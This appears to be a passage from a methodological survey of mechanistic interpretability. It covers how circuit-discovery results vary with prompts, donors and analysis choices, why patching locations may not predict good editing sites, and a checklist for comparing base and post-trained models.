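Researchers often compare models by listing the most important components in each and counting how many they share. But a list can change with the batch of prompts even when the model stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this by repeating the search on resampled data, with different altered prompts or with different settings, and computing the overlap between the sets of connections found, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>:

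$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Suppose circuits from two different models have 20 connections each and share 12, which gives an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43. If two batches of prompts on the same model give an overlap of 0.45, there is hardly any evidence that the models differ. Few comparisons of base and post-trained models report this same-model baseline, and without it a count of shared heads is hard to interpret.

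The choice of donor prompts has a similar effect. On a task about tracking objects, Mazaheri paired the same prompts with donors in four ways and tested 42 components each time. In the four tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had a significant effect, and only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the components that were significant in only some tests were single heads with very small effects. If each model were tested with only one pairing, two identical models could appear to differ by eight components.

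Rewording the prompts also changes circuits, and more data may not fix this. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) present a search method that substantially reduces the variation between batches. They attribute the variation between wordings to the model itself, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. A circuit found with one template is therefore correct for that template but not for the whole task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it, though the guarantee does not cover larger changes.

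A patching result can also depend on the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices together and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. If two research groups study different models with different settings, some of the difference between their results may come from the settings.

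Even a repeatable search may not identify a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could fit more than one algorithm. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of a selected group of neurons. Alternative groups that produced the same answer were common when the model was unsure and less so when it was confident.

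Differences in confidence could particularly distort comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. Yao and colleagues found that post-training tends to increase a model's lead for its own answer. The base model might therefore seem to have many interchangeable circuits and the post-trained version only one, even if both process the prompt in the same way. Comparing them on questions where they are about equally confident would reduce this problem.

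### Finding a cause and choosing where to edit

The place where a patch has the largest effect may not be the best place to change a model's behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not help predict which MLP layer would be best to edit. Meng and colleagues had assumed that the two places would match when they used edits to check causal tracing.

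An edit may succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because it only has to write a signal that later layers respond to more strongly than the old fact. Edits at many layers could do that, so a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the model normally uses that layer for the fact.

An effect that patching has located can also be hard to edit, as in the code models. Zhang and colleagues studied a second cue, a comment at the top of the file that makes the file look like a homework exercise. Patching showed that information about the comment and about the neighbouring function reached the position where the model starts to write at similar depths. Steering the models along a direction that separates placeholders from real code fully reversed the effect of the file comment, by 1.22 to 2.78 times its size, but reversed only 1% to 23% of the effect of the neighbouring function.

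Gupta and colleagues' work on misleading cues has a similar gap. Copying the base model's weights into heads that carry the cue did not reduce cue-following. Someone comparing only the effects of edits might have concluded that those heads were not involved. If an edit at one layer works in one model and fails in another, the two models may still use the same mechanism and differ only in how easily a new signal overrides it. Researchers who want to know where to edit have to try several places, including some that patching ranks low.

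### A checklist for comparing models

- Patch in both directions, using the same kind of replacement in each model. A part that seems unnecessary may have a backup.
- Compare the result with random components from the same layers, in sets of the same size. If possible, match the damage they do as well.
- Choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, with new wordings and several donor pairings. Measure how much the result varies within each model before comparing models.
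- Patch the chosen components together as well as one at a time, since their effects may not add up.
- Fix the metric, the controls and the threshold for success in advance, and report any that fail. A control chosen after a failure, like the second set for Tulu-3, is weaker evidence than one chosen before.
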